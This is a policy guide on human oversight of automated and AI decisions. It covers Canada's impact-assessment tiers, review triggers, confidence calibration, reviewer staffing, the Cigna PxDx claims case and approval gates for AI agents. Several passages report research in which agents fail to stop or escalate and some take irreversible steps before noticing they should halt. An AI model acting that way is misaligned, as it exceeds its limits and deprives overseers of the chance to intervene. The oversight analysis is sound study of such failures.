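Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers about 97 federal institutions and sorts systems into four levels. A department completes the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, at the start of design and again before launch. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% puts the system at level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III, and anything higher at level IV. Departments must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

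The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lets systems at levels I and II decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Level III systems also need approval from the head of the department, and level IV systems need it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, but appears to have kept this dividing line. The consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), retained it and added that people must be able to override systems at the lower levels too. Button, a firm that advises Canadian governments, also places mandatory human intervention at level III in its guide to the amended directive. Older systems had to comply by 24 June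 2026, a date that *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on AI risk management in Canada, also gives.

The tool's numerical score has weaknesses that an organisation shouldn't copy, even though it looks more objective than a manager's opinion. The tool adds up points from different areas, and the questions about the decision and its impact carry at most 60 of the 169 points. A system with the maximum for both and nothing elsewhere would therefore score 36% and be placed at level II. Real systems would score points in other areas too, but the total could still understate a grave impact.

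Good safeguards also reduce the score. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at level III. If the department earns at least 62 of the 77 points for mitigation, the tool deducts 15% of the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to level II, which doesn't require a person to make the final decision. The mitigation questions cover useful safeguards such as privacy and audit trails, but these don't correct a wrong refusal before it reaches the claimant.

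The tool's instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know, so on risk questions they score unknown risks as low. An internal policy should instead assume the higher risk until someone finds out. Button adds that departments score their own systems without independent verification.

The three regimes compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act | M-25-21 | Canada's directive |
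|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Public and private providers and deployers | US federal agencies | About 97 federal institutions |
| What sets the trigger | A listed use, or a role in a regulated product | The output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | A system makes or supports an administrative decision; its score sets the level |
| Does human involvement remove the duties? | No, under the draft guidelines | Not by itself | No |
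| What oversight must include | Overseers who can override and stop the system | "Suitable" oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | A human final decision at levels III and IV |
| Main compliance date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | April 2026 | 24 June 2026 for older systems |

### Three hard cases

Recruitment tools that employers describe as only ranking applicants often still determine which applications a recruiter reads first. When there are thousands of applications, nobody may ever read the ones at the bottom. The Canadian guide explicitly covers résumé-screening tools. Under the EU draft, a tool intended for ranking job applicants would still be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

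The outcome can differ under UK law. The ICO describes a recruiter who reviews all the scores, profiles and interview responses, can also consult CVs, and then decides on each candidate. It considers that meaningful human involvement, so the UK's rules on automated decisions don't apply. An employer using the same tool in the same way in Dublin and London could therefore have a high-risk system in Dublin without making automated decisions in London. The two laws are compatible because the EU classifies the tool, while the UK examines how people reach the decision.

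An internal policy should put the ranking tool in its top tier and require someone to review rejections before they take effect. It should also require checks on what recruiters do in practice. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

A general chatbot that caseworkers use to draft refusals is harder to classify. Its provider probably didn't intend it for benefits decisions, and Arthur Cox reports that a system with no listed intended purpose cannot be high-risk under the draft. But the office has now given the chatbot a new purpose, and should take legal advice on whether that changes the office's duties. The Canadian guide excludes drafting that does not affect anyone's rights, but it covers chatbots that recommend a course of action to officers and tools that summarise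 a client's information for an eligibility decision.

The most important factor is whether the caseworker decides the claim before opening the chatbot. If the caseworker has already refused the claim and written down the reason, asking the chatbot to put that reason in plain English is getting help with wording. The caseworker should still read the letter before it goes out, because a wrong appeal deadline could make the claimant lose the right to appeal. A caseworker who pastes in the whole file and asks for a refusal letter is also getting reasons from the chatbot, and fluent reasons can make a weak refusal look sound. The office should treat a chatbot used this way like the claims system. It could require caseworkers to save their decision and reason before they start drafting, so that the timestamps show the order.

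The third case is a tool that staff adopted without permission. Suppose a caseworker has spent months pasting claimants' letters into a personal chatbot account to get summaries. Even if the caseworker considers this a trial, the Canadian guide treats small pilots as live use if their outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. M-25-21 exempts pilots from its minimum practices only if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency should also let people opt out where possible, and must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

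The office should stop the tool's use on live claims, find out which past claims it affected and recheck those that were refused. It also has to deal with the personal data that has left its control. Then it can put the tool through the same five steps as any other. If caseworkers need summaries because the files are too long, an approved tool may be the best answer. The office should be slow to punish people who come forward, because disciplining them may discourage others from doing the same.

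### Who may grant an exemption

Some systems will not be able to meet every rule, and if a policy has no formal exemption process, people are likely to make informal exceptions. M-25-21 offers a fairly complete model. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a specific system only after assessing that system's risks in context and making a written finding. The finding must show that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights or unacceptably hinder the agency's essential work.

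This waiver process has two weaknesses. The chief AI officers who sign waivers must also promote AI adoption, so they have a reason to want the systems running. They must also certify each waiver every year, but no rule limits how many times they can do so. In Canada, the responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer approve a request for an exception before it goes to a government-wide review board. A smaller organisation can get some of the same protection by choosing a signatory who does not run the project.

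| | M-25-21 waiver | A possible rule for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The chief AI officer, who may not delegate the task | A director who runs neither the claims service nor the AI project |
| On what evidence | A written risk assessment specific to the system and its context | The same, plus results from a test on old claims |
| For how long | No fixed end, but the officer must recertify it every year and reassess it after significant changes | Six months, after which it lapses unless the director signs again on new evidence |
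| Who hears of it | OMB within 30 days, and the public through a summary | The reviewers, the internal auditors and the public |

Reviewers belong in the last row because they may otherwise assume that a safeguard the office has waived is in place. The office should also keep one list of all its exemptions, because several small waivers for the same system can add up to no oversight, and a director who sees them one at a time may not notice.

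### Systems that need too much correction

If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the EDPS checklist treats this as a sign of defective design and advises the organisation not to put the system into production until it has properly mitigated the risks. M-25-21 similarly tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI when proper mitigation is impossible.

The EDPS does not define "frequent". At the benefits office, perfect reviewers would correct 40 recommendations a day, or one in 25. That rate might be tolerable for a tool that sorts email, but much less so if most of the 40 were wrongful refusals. The office should set its limit before launch, while it can still easily abandon the system, and should base the limit on the harm that remains after review, since real reviewers will miss some of the 40.

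It should also count only corrections. Some systems are designed to pass difficult claims to a person, and a policy may require a signature on every refusal, so staff can do a lot of work without necessarily fixing the system's mistakes. A low number of corrections doesn't prove that the system is good either, since reviewers who trust it too much will rarely correct it. To find out how much correction a system needs, the office has to test it on claims whose right answers are already known.

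## Which cases go to a reviewer, and how many reviewers that takes

Review takes time, so an organisation has to choose which of its AI system's outputs people check. It does this through case-level triggers in its oversight policy, and the number of cases these triggers select determines how many reviewers it needs. If it writes the triggers before working out the staffing, its reviewers will probably have to hurry.

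### Kinds of trigger and how they fail

The table gives a possible rule of each kind for the benefits office.

| Trigger | Possible rule | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcome | A reviewer examines every recommendation to refuse | Wrong approvals go through unseen |
| Low confidence | A reviewer examines approvals whose confidence score is below a threshold | The system is confident and wrong |
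| Conflicting evidence | Software flags a claim if the payslip and the declared income differ by more than €50 | The conflict is between documents that the software doesn't compare |
| Unusual input | Software flags claims unlike those in the system's test data | A strange claim resembles ordinary ones on the features that the software measures |
| Request from the person affected | A reviewer examines any decision that a claimant challenges | Few people ask |
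| Random sampling | A reviewer examines a random 5% of the remaining approvals | A small sample is slow to show a rare fault |
| Event | A model update, or five complaints in a week about one type of claim, leads to extra review | The supplier updates the model without notice, or nobody counts the complaints |

The adverse-outcome trigger is easy to apply and protects the people who stand to lose most. At the benefits office, though, it misses 25 of the day's 40 wrong recommendations because they are approvals. The policy also has to define an adverse outcome, since an approval for half the amount claimed is partly a refusal.

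The situations in which the EDPS wants a welfare system to alert a person include conflicting evidence, such as income records that contradict a claimant's declaration. Ordinary software can make that comparison, but how the office responds to a mismatch matters as much as the check. Under Robodebt, such mismatches often led straight to debt notices, when somebody could have asked the claimant for an explanation. The office also needs to set the tolerance carefully, because a rule that flags differences of a few cents will fill the queue with rounding errors.

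Unusual inputs are harder to send to a reviewer, because the system may not detect that they are unusual. The EDPS describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The car could hardly have handed over control because of an obstacle it had not detected. Confidence scores are not a reliable way to catch such inputs. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, notes that even where a language model's assessment of its own answers is informative on familiar data, it gets worse when the data change. The office would do better to use a separate check to flag unfamiliar claims, such as those containing document types absent from the test data.

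A request from the person affected should always lead to a review, but a low number of requests does not show that the decisions are right. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna, an American health insurer, expected only 5% of people to appeal against one kind of denial, which software proposed and doctors signed. One patient, a physician, appealed over a $350 blood test. Cigna rejected his first appeal, and he won only when an outside doctor reviewed the case, seven months after the test.

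Random sampling can find errors that every other trigger misses, because it doesn't depend on anyone's theory about which cases are risky. Software should draw the sample, because a supervisor who picks cases by hand will tend to pick interesting ones. The EDPS checklist recommends sampling decision logs at a defined rate, such as 10%, and including a mix of positive and negative outcomes.

Events, by contrast, affect the whole system. After an update, the office might raise its sample from 5% to 20% for two weeks. The EDPS also wants organisations to reconsider their oversight arrangements whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make reviewers' earlier training obsolete. The office can't do either if the supplier changes the model without telling the office, so the contract should require notice.

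### Why systems keep difficult cases

Gaube and colleagues use the term *handover* for an arrangement in which a system handles the easy claims and passes the rest to a person. They treat it as the least demanding form of effective oversight, less demanding than spotting the system's errors or forming a partnership in which person and system together outperform either alone. But the EDPS lists the belief that handover is reliable among the flawed assumptions that organisations make. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no way to stop or alert someone.

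Current AI agents often fail to stop when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed by a single change, and the agent should have carried out one and refused or asked for clarification on the other. For example, an agent asked to write a briefing on an approved 2024 policy should have stopped when the file's data gave the year as 2024 but the official registry gave it as 2025. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 stayed below 50%. (Acting at random could not score above 25%.) The ability to stop was largely independent of the ability to do the tasks, so an office can't assume that a more capable system will be better at handing cases to a reviewer. Some agents noticed the reason to stop only after taking an irreversible step, a problem that approval gates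 have to address.

Models also differ widely in when they ask for help. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then decide whether to act on each prediction or escalate it to a person. They told the models how accurate such predictions usually were, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half its cases. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. Two other models were so cautious that their estimates were above 100%. A benefits office that let the model decide when to escalate would in effect let its supplier set the review rate, and could change that rate drastically by switching to a cheaper version.

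Instructions and training help a model decide when to escalate a case, but they have limits. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and let it reason for longer, the share of cases in which it made the better choice rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. They also trained a small model to work out the expected cost of each choice, after which it chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision it had not been trained on. But its score fell to about 84% when they stopped telling it how accurate the predictions were, because it made up a figure. The model had learned to apply the rule, but someone still had to give it a sound estimate of the chance of error.

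### What a confidence score can do

A low-confidence trigger relies on the system's own estimate of that chance, which can be good in two ways. A score is *calibrated* if the system is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. It *discriminates* if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. If the benefits system reported 96% confidence in every recommendation, it would be calibrated, since 960 of the 1,000 are right, but the score would be useless for choosing cases. Discrimination matters more for a trigger, because an office can correct for a score that is always ten points too high by moving the threshold.

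Language models' stated confidence helps predict whether they are right, but it is often less reliable than it appears. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Their confidence rose with accuracy, but they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, they reported 34.2% confidence when the true chance of being right was 9.6%. This makes stated confidence a poor way to decide which cases go to a reviewer, because it is most inflated on the difficult ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the reasoning models were considerably better calibrated than the others.

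ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, several of them released in 2026, on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). Guessing at random and claiming 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of Google's newest models at the time. One volunteer makes a thin human baseline, and quiz questions are a long way from benefit claims. Still, a gap that wide between models is a good reason to test the one the office will actually use.

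Small models, which are cheap to run on large volumes of claims, may be especially poor at stating how confident they should be. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models encode well-calibrated information about their own accuracy internally, but their stated confidence barely reflects it. The paper used this internal information to correct the stated figure. An office that rents a model over the internet usually can't access the model's internals, so its supplier would have to make the correction.

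Confidence thresholds can work well when the score separates right answers from wrong ones. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a tool that detects AI-written peer reviews. Its confidence averaged 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. With a threshold of 0.80, the tool classified 79% of peer reviews without human help and got 94.7% of those right.

*RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) shows how a cautious threshold can overload reviewers. Its system classifies defects in industrial surfaces and sends any image that scores below 0.90 to a person. On the test images, that rule sent 237 of 270 to a person to catch two errors. Both errors were among the 14 images that scored below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews. The developers could not have known that in advance, and a threshold chosen to fit two known errors may well miss the next one. *READY or Not* (2026),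 a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, avoids this problem by choosing the threshold on one set of cases, freezing it, and measuring the results on a different set.

Some organisations use two thresholds. Software accepts cases that score above the higher one, rejects cases that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) found in simulations that beyond a certain point, more review added very little accuracy. The benefits office needs only one threshold, because it doesn't want software to refuse anyone on its own.

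Suppose 90 of the 850 approvals score below the office's threshold, and 13 of those are wrong, as are 12 of the remaining 760. The score separates correct approvals from wrong ones quite well, since the error rate is 14.4% below the threshold and 1.6% above it. Even so, nearly half of the wrong approvals score above it.

### The value of reviewing a case

Whether a group of cases is worth reviewing depends on the reviewers as well as the system. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong. Among reviewed outputs, the detection rate *d* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the false-override rate *f* is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly replace. *C* is the cost of a wrong decision, and *c* is the cost of one review.

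With probability *p* the output is wrong, and the reviewer then corrects it with probability *d*, so review saves *Cpd* on average. With probability 1 − *p* the output is right, and the reviewer then spoils it with probability *f*, which costs *C*(1 − *p*)*f*. The office also pays for the reviewer's time. Putting these together:

Value of a review = *C*[*pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*] − *c*

Even if review took no time, it would improve accuracy only where reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. This happens when *pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*, or equivalently *p* > *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of its wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of its right decisions that they change to wrong ones.

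Suppose the office has tested its reviewers on claims with known answers and found that *d* is 0.70 and *f* is 0.04. A wrong decision costs €900 on average and a review costs €10. The break-even error rate is then 0.04/0.74, or 5.4%. Once the office counts the €10, it rises to 6.9%, which makes no difference to the choice here:

| Group | Cases | Wrong | Error rate (*p*) | Value of one review | Rule | Reviews |
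|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 150 | 15 | 10.0% | €20.60 | Review all | 150 |
| Low-confidence approvals | 90 | 13 | 14.4% | €50.20 | Review all | 90 |
| Other approvals | 760 | 12 | 1.6% | −€35.48 | Sample 5% | 38 |

That makes 278 reviews a day, which cover 28.6 of the 40 errors on average (the sample of 38 contributes 0.6). At these rates, reviewers correct about 20 errors and make about ten good recommendations wrong, leaving about 30 wrong decisions. Reviewing all 1,000 recommendations would be worse, because reviewers would correct 28 errors but introduce 38, leaving about 50 wrong decisions.

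The reviewers' own mistakes cause this result. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a simpler rule, in which a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. With the office's figures that threshold is 98.9%, so every group in the table would qualify for full review, including the 760 approvals that are right 98.4% of the time. Their formula assumes that the person who takes over makes no mistakes, and an office that assumes the same will send reviewers far too many cases.

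The daily sample of 38 loses about €1,350 by the formula. The office accepts this loss because without a sample it would have little chance of noticing if the 12 errors became 50. Over 20 working days, reviewers would see 760 of these approvals, correct about eight of the 12 wrong ones and override about 30 correct ones. If the office counted every override as an error, it would estimate the error rate at 5%, three times the true figure. A second person should therefore settle each sampled case where the reviewer disagrees with the system, before any change takes effect.

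### What the formula leaves out

Legal duties apply whatever value the formula gives. If the office's refusals were wrong only 3% of the time, reviewing them would make decisions slightly less accurate, but an office at level III of Canada's scheme would still need a person to make each final decision. In California, only a competent licensed physician may deny care as medically unnecessary, according to the statute cited in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). An organisation that must review cases with a low error rate should try to lower its reviewers' false-override rate.

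Using a single cost *C* for both kinds of error is also crude. Suppose a wrong refusal costs €3,000, while a wrong approval still costs €900. The value of reviewing a refusal then rises from about €21 to about €168. But reviewing a low-confidence approval goes from a gain of about €50 to a loss of about €22, because every correct approval that a reviewer overturns becomes a wrong refusal. The office could deal with this by having a second person confirm any change from approval to refusal. Reviewers would propose only about 12 such changes a day among the low-confidence approvals, so the extra check would cost little.

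An average error rate can also hide a group with a much higher one. The 760 ordinary approvals might include 20 claims from self-employed people, three of them wrong. That group's error rate would be 15%, which would justify reviewing all 20, but the office would see this only if it broke its results down by type of claimant. The office also should not assume that *d* and *f* are constant. Reviewers may catch 90% of arithmetic errors but 30% of misjudged hardship cases, and their rates may change when they are tired or when errors become rare.

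Finally, the formula counts only corrections to individual decisions. A review can also reveal a pattern that leads the office to fix the system, or assure a claimant that somebody read the file. An office may reasonably pay for reviews for either reason, but it should say so, because otherwise a review that makes decisions less accurate can be mistaken for a safeguard.

### From triggers to staff

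At 10 minutes each, 278 reviews take 46.3 hours. A reviewer with six review hours a day can complete 36, so the office needs eight reviewers at work every day and must employ more to cover holidays. Eight reviewers can handle 288 cases a day, ten more than needed, but if one of them is ill, 26 cases go unreviewed that day.

If the office sampled 10% of ordinary approvals instead of 5%, it would need a ninth reviewer. The EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. If two people separately reviewed each of the 150 refusals, the office would have 428 reviews a day and need 12 reviewers.

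Ten minutes is an average, and the office should measure the review time for each type of case. The EDPS points out that checking whether a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Comparing a payslip with a declared income may take two minutes, while a case of undocumented hardship may take half an hour.

Suppose the office has only five reviewers, with 30 review hours between them. If they try to clear the whole queue, they can spend only 6.5 minutes on each case. The detection rate will probably fall, even though nobody decided to lower the standard of review. According to the formula, reviewing refusals loses money once the detection rate drops below about 43%, even though each review costs less and even if reviewers spoil no more good decisions than before.

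If the office instead keeps to 10 minutes per review, five reviewers complete 180 reviews a day and leave 98 cases over. The policy must specify whether those cases wait or go out unreviewed. If they wait, the backlog reaches 1,960 after 20 working days, and some of the people in it are waiting for money they are entitled to. If they go out unreviewed, the office is not reviewing every case that the policy says it will. One workable rule would be to hold all refusals until they are reviewed, but send out low-confidence approvals after two days and have a reviewer check them later. The office should not cut the sample first, because it is the main way to find errors among the ordinary approvals.

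A rule like that can help an office through a temporary shortage of reviewers, but not a permanent one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) treats reviewers' hours as a fixed limit when setting a confidence threshold, and counts the errors that remain after review. If no threshold satisfies all the limits, the paper concludes that the system does not qualify to process documents on its own. The office's five reviewers can't review even the 240 refusals and low-confidence approvals, so it should hire more people, narrow the system's use or postpone the launch.

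The EDPS checklist includes several measures to protect reviewers' time. Organisations should set a maximum workload for each shift and give reviewers no other tasks while they are overseeing the system. They should require "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, and rotate staff between tasks so that review doesn't become a habit. The checklist gives no figures, so each organisation has to set its own. At the benefits office the maximum would be 36 cases a shift, and a reviewer who reached it would stop even if the queue was long. The office could combine rotation with single-task shifts by scheduling each task for half a day, for example review in the morning and telephone enquiries in the afternoon. That would halve each person's review hours, so the office would need twice as many trained reviewers.

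### Cigna's claims reviews

Cigna's claims-review process, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), had a clear rule for which claims went to a doctor, but by ProPublica's account the doctors spent almost no time reviewing them. Software checked the procedure on each bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If they didn't match, the claim went to a Cigna doctor for denial. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum from internal documents and interviews, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 took about ten seconds. Each doctor also received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

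On those figures, Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. At one minute each, they would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 20 doctors reviewing for six hours every working day. At 10 minutes each, as at the benefits office, they would have taken about 200 doctors. The former executive who developed the system told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would be an "administrative hassle", and it would have meant hiring many more doctors. A reviewer with 1.2 seconds and no file would catch almost no errors that don't show in the codes. One such error was the denial of the physician's $350 blood test, which had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency but which the software couldn't match to an approved diagnosis.

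Cigna disputes this account in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, which describes PxDx as simple code-matching that uses no algorithms or AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The company says the process pays 94% of the claims automatically, that review happens after treatment and so denies nobody care, and that medical directors do review the mismatches. Simple rules need oversight too, because a person can approve their output without checking it just as easily. The 94% figure covers only claims the software paid, so it doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the ones they denied.

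Policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of the case. It ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, because it accepted Cigna's evidence that the company had not used PxDx on their claims. The remaining plaintiffs can still argue that Cigna breached its duties to members by denying claims without a doctor's individual judgement, and two of them can argue that it broke California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News explained that a ruling at that stage doesn't decide who is right.

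In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed two months later, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before they approved a denial. That list does not mention the patient's medical record, so the two sides may disagree more about whether the doctors saw enough information than about what they saw.

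No court has yet ruled on that point. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class of policyholders by 29 October 2026 and that arguments on it continue until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

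## When an AI agent needs approval to act

The claims system at the benefits office only recommends a decision, so a reviewer can examine the recommendation before it affects anyone. An AI agent carries out a series of actions, and the early ones take effect before it finishes. A policy for agents therefore has to specify which actions trigger review, as well as which decisions. The usual method is an approval gate, a point where the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts.

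Suppose the office also has an agent that updates existing claims. When a claimant writes in about a new job, the agent reads the message, opens the employer's letter, changes the income on the claim, stops the next payment and sends the claimant a decision. If it misreads the start date, every later step builds on the mistake. A reviewer who checks the day's decisions at five o'clock might well catch the mistake, but that is too late if the agent stopped the payment in the morning and the claimant's rent was due at noon.

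Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that anyone who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it. Agents work fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow. Small error rates also add up over long chains of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, completes a 20-step chain correctly about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

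Because agents often fail to stop when they should, as Liu and colleagues found, the software around the agent has to enforce the gate.

### Sorting actions into classes

An office can sort its agent's actions by whether they can be undone, how many people they affect, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether they expose sensitive data.

Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks, because it depends on an action's effects as well as on the database entry. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a change that commits an organisation to a contract or a sale. It can also be easy to misjudge how many people an action affects. Unlike a wrong edit to one claim, which affects a single claimant, a wrong edit to a standard letter affects everyone who receives it.

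Access to sensitive data is a risk even when the agent changes nothing. IMDA lists access to such data and access to outside systems as separate risk factors, and an agent with both can leak what it reads. The benefits office can be less strict about which files its agent opens if the agent has no way to send them outside the office.

As with whole systems, the worst rating should decide the class. For the benefits agent, the rules might look like this:

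| Class | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Free | The agent acts, and the system log records it, but nobody has to check | Read the office's guidance, or an ordinary document on the claim it is working on |
| Logged | The agent acts, and a named person checks the entries later | Correct a phone number, update a claimant's income, open a medical report |
| Approved beforehand | The agent waits for a person's consent | Stop a payment, send a decision |
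| Forbidden | The software blocks the action | Delete a claim, change a claimant's bank details, open a claim outside the agent's queue |

Written instructions to the agent are a weak way to enforce these rules. IMDA prefers access controls, which make it impossible for the agent to use a tool. It also recommends denying by default any new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval policy, so that the agent can't act without approval just because nobody anticipated the action.

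In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells automation software, applied a similar scheme to internal IT tickets. It scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

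The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates. Its lowest tier also seems too lenient. Dayos classes password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but someone whose access is withdrawn still knows what they have read. The person who raised the ticket also confirms the agent's proposal, which is a poor check if that person shouldn't have access.

### Four hundred approvals or ten

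Suppose the benefits agent takes 400 actions a day. It reads data 340 times, makes 50 reversible edits, and stops a payment or sends a decision 10 times.

If a person had to approve all 400 requests at ten minutes each, the work would take about 67 hours a day and require 12 reviewers. The office needs only eight for its entire claims system. A single reviewer with six hours would have 54 seconds for each request, and 85% of the requests would be for permission to read something. Approving only the payments and decisions would take one person an hour and 40 minutes.

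The smaller number is the better choice, but it leaves 390 actions that nobody sees beforehand. The edits are the most worrying, because later decisions rely on them as evidence. An approver might see an income above the limit in a claim and correctly conclude from that figure that payments should stop. But if the agent entered the income 20 minutes earlier after misreading a letter, the approver has only checked the agent's decision against the agent's own mistake.

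An approval gate also can't catch an agent's failure to act. If a claimant writes to report losing a job and the agent files the letter without acting on it, the approver receives no request.

The office can check much of this work without adding approval steps. It could show a reviewer all 50 edits together at the end of the day, with the old and new values side by side. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi recommend this kind of batch review in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, because people judge related actions better when they see them together. Software could check things that need no judgement, such as whether a date on the claim matches the date on the form. The reviewer could also look at a random 5% of the reads, or 17 a day, to check for files the agent had no reason to open. At one minute for each edit and two for each sampled read, the reviews and the ten approvals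 would take about three hours in total.

A wrong edit can still go unnoticed for several hours, so the office should hold any payment or decision that relies on one of the agent's edits until a person has checked that edit.

### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call it *approval fatigue* when an agent asks for consent so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The person is usually trying to finish their own work with the agent's help. To judge a request properly, they also have to remember the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could follow, and these details may be scattered across long logs. Routine decisions encourage quick, habitual thinking, and people do not easily switch to careful analysis mid-task.

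Experience doesn't remove the problem. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues review, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Those shortcuts save time, but an approver who relies on them will miss an agent that departs from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training an agent on users' approvals could create a feedback loop. Tired users may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later requests even harder to judge.

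This position paper has no experiment of its own, so an office can't use it to determine how many approval requests a person can handle. It cites a 2026 Anthropic post whose title describes "auto mode" in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as a safer way to skip permissions.

A high approval rate for such requests doesn't prove that users are fatigued. If 394 of the benefits agent's 400 proposed actions were right, a perfect approver would approve 98.5% of them, and someone who never looked would approve 100%. An office could hardly tell these two approvers apart from the approval rate alone.

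*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with every request, and finds that sending that reviewer more actions can be less safe than sending fewer. The results come from applying the model to real scored data, not from observing people at work, but simple arithmetic shows why they are plausible.

Let *H* be the daily harm from wrong actions among the ten serious ones, and *h* the harm from wrong actions among the other 390. Let *d*₁₀ be the approver's detection rate with ten requests a day and *d*₄₀₀ the rate with 400. The first policy prevents *d*₁₀*H* of harm and the second prevents *d*₄₀₀(*H* + *h*). Approving everything is therefore better only if:

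*d*₄₀₀ / *d*₁₀ > *H* / (*H* + *h*)

Suppose two of the ten serious actions are wrong and would cost €3,000 each, while four of the other 390 are wrong and would cost €50 each. Then *H* is €6,000, *h* is €200, and the right-hand side is 0.97. An approver who catches 70% of errors when reviewing ten requests would have to catch almost 68% when reviewing 400, with 54 seconds for each, to prevent the same loss. This calculation leaves out the approver's time and the good actions they would wrongly refuse, both of which count against requiring approval for every action.

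The result depends heavily on *h*. If wrong edits lead to wrong refusals, *h* might be €3,000, and requiring approval for everything would be better as long as the detection rate stayed above 47%. So the office needs to trace the consequences of its agent's errors before it treats them as minor.

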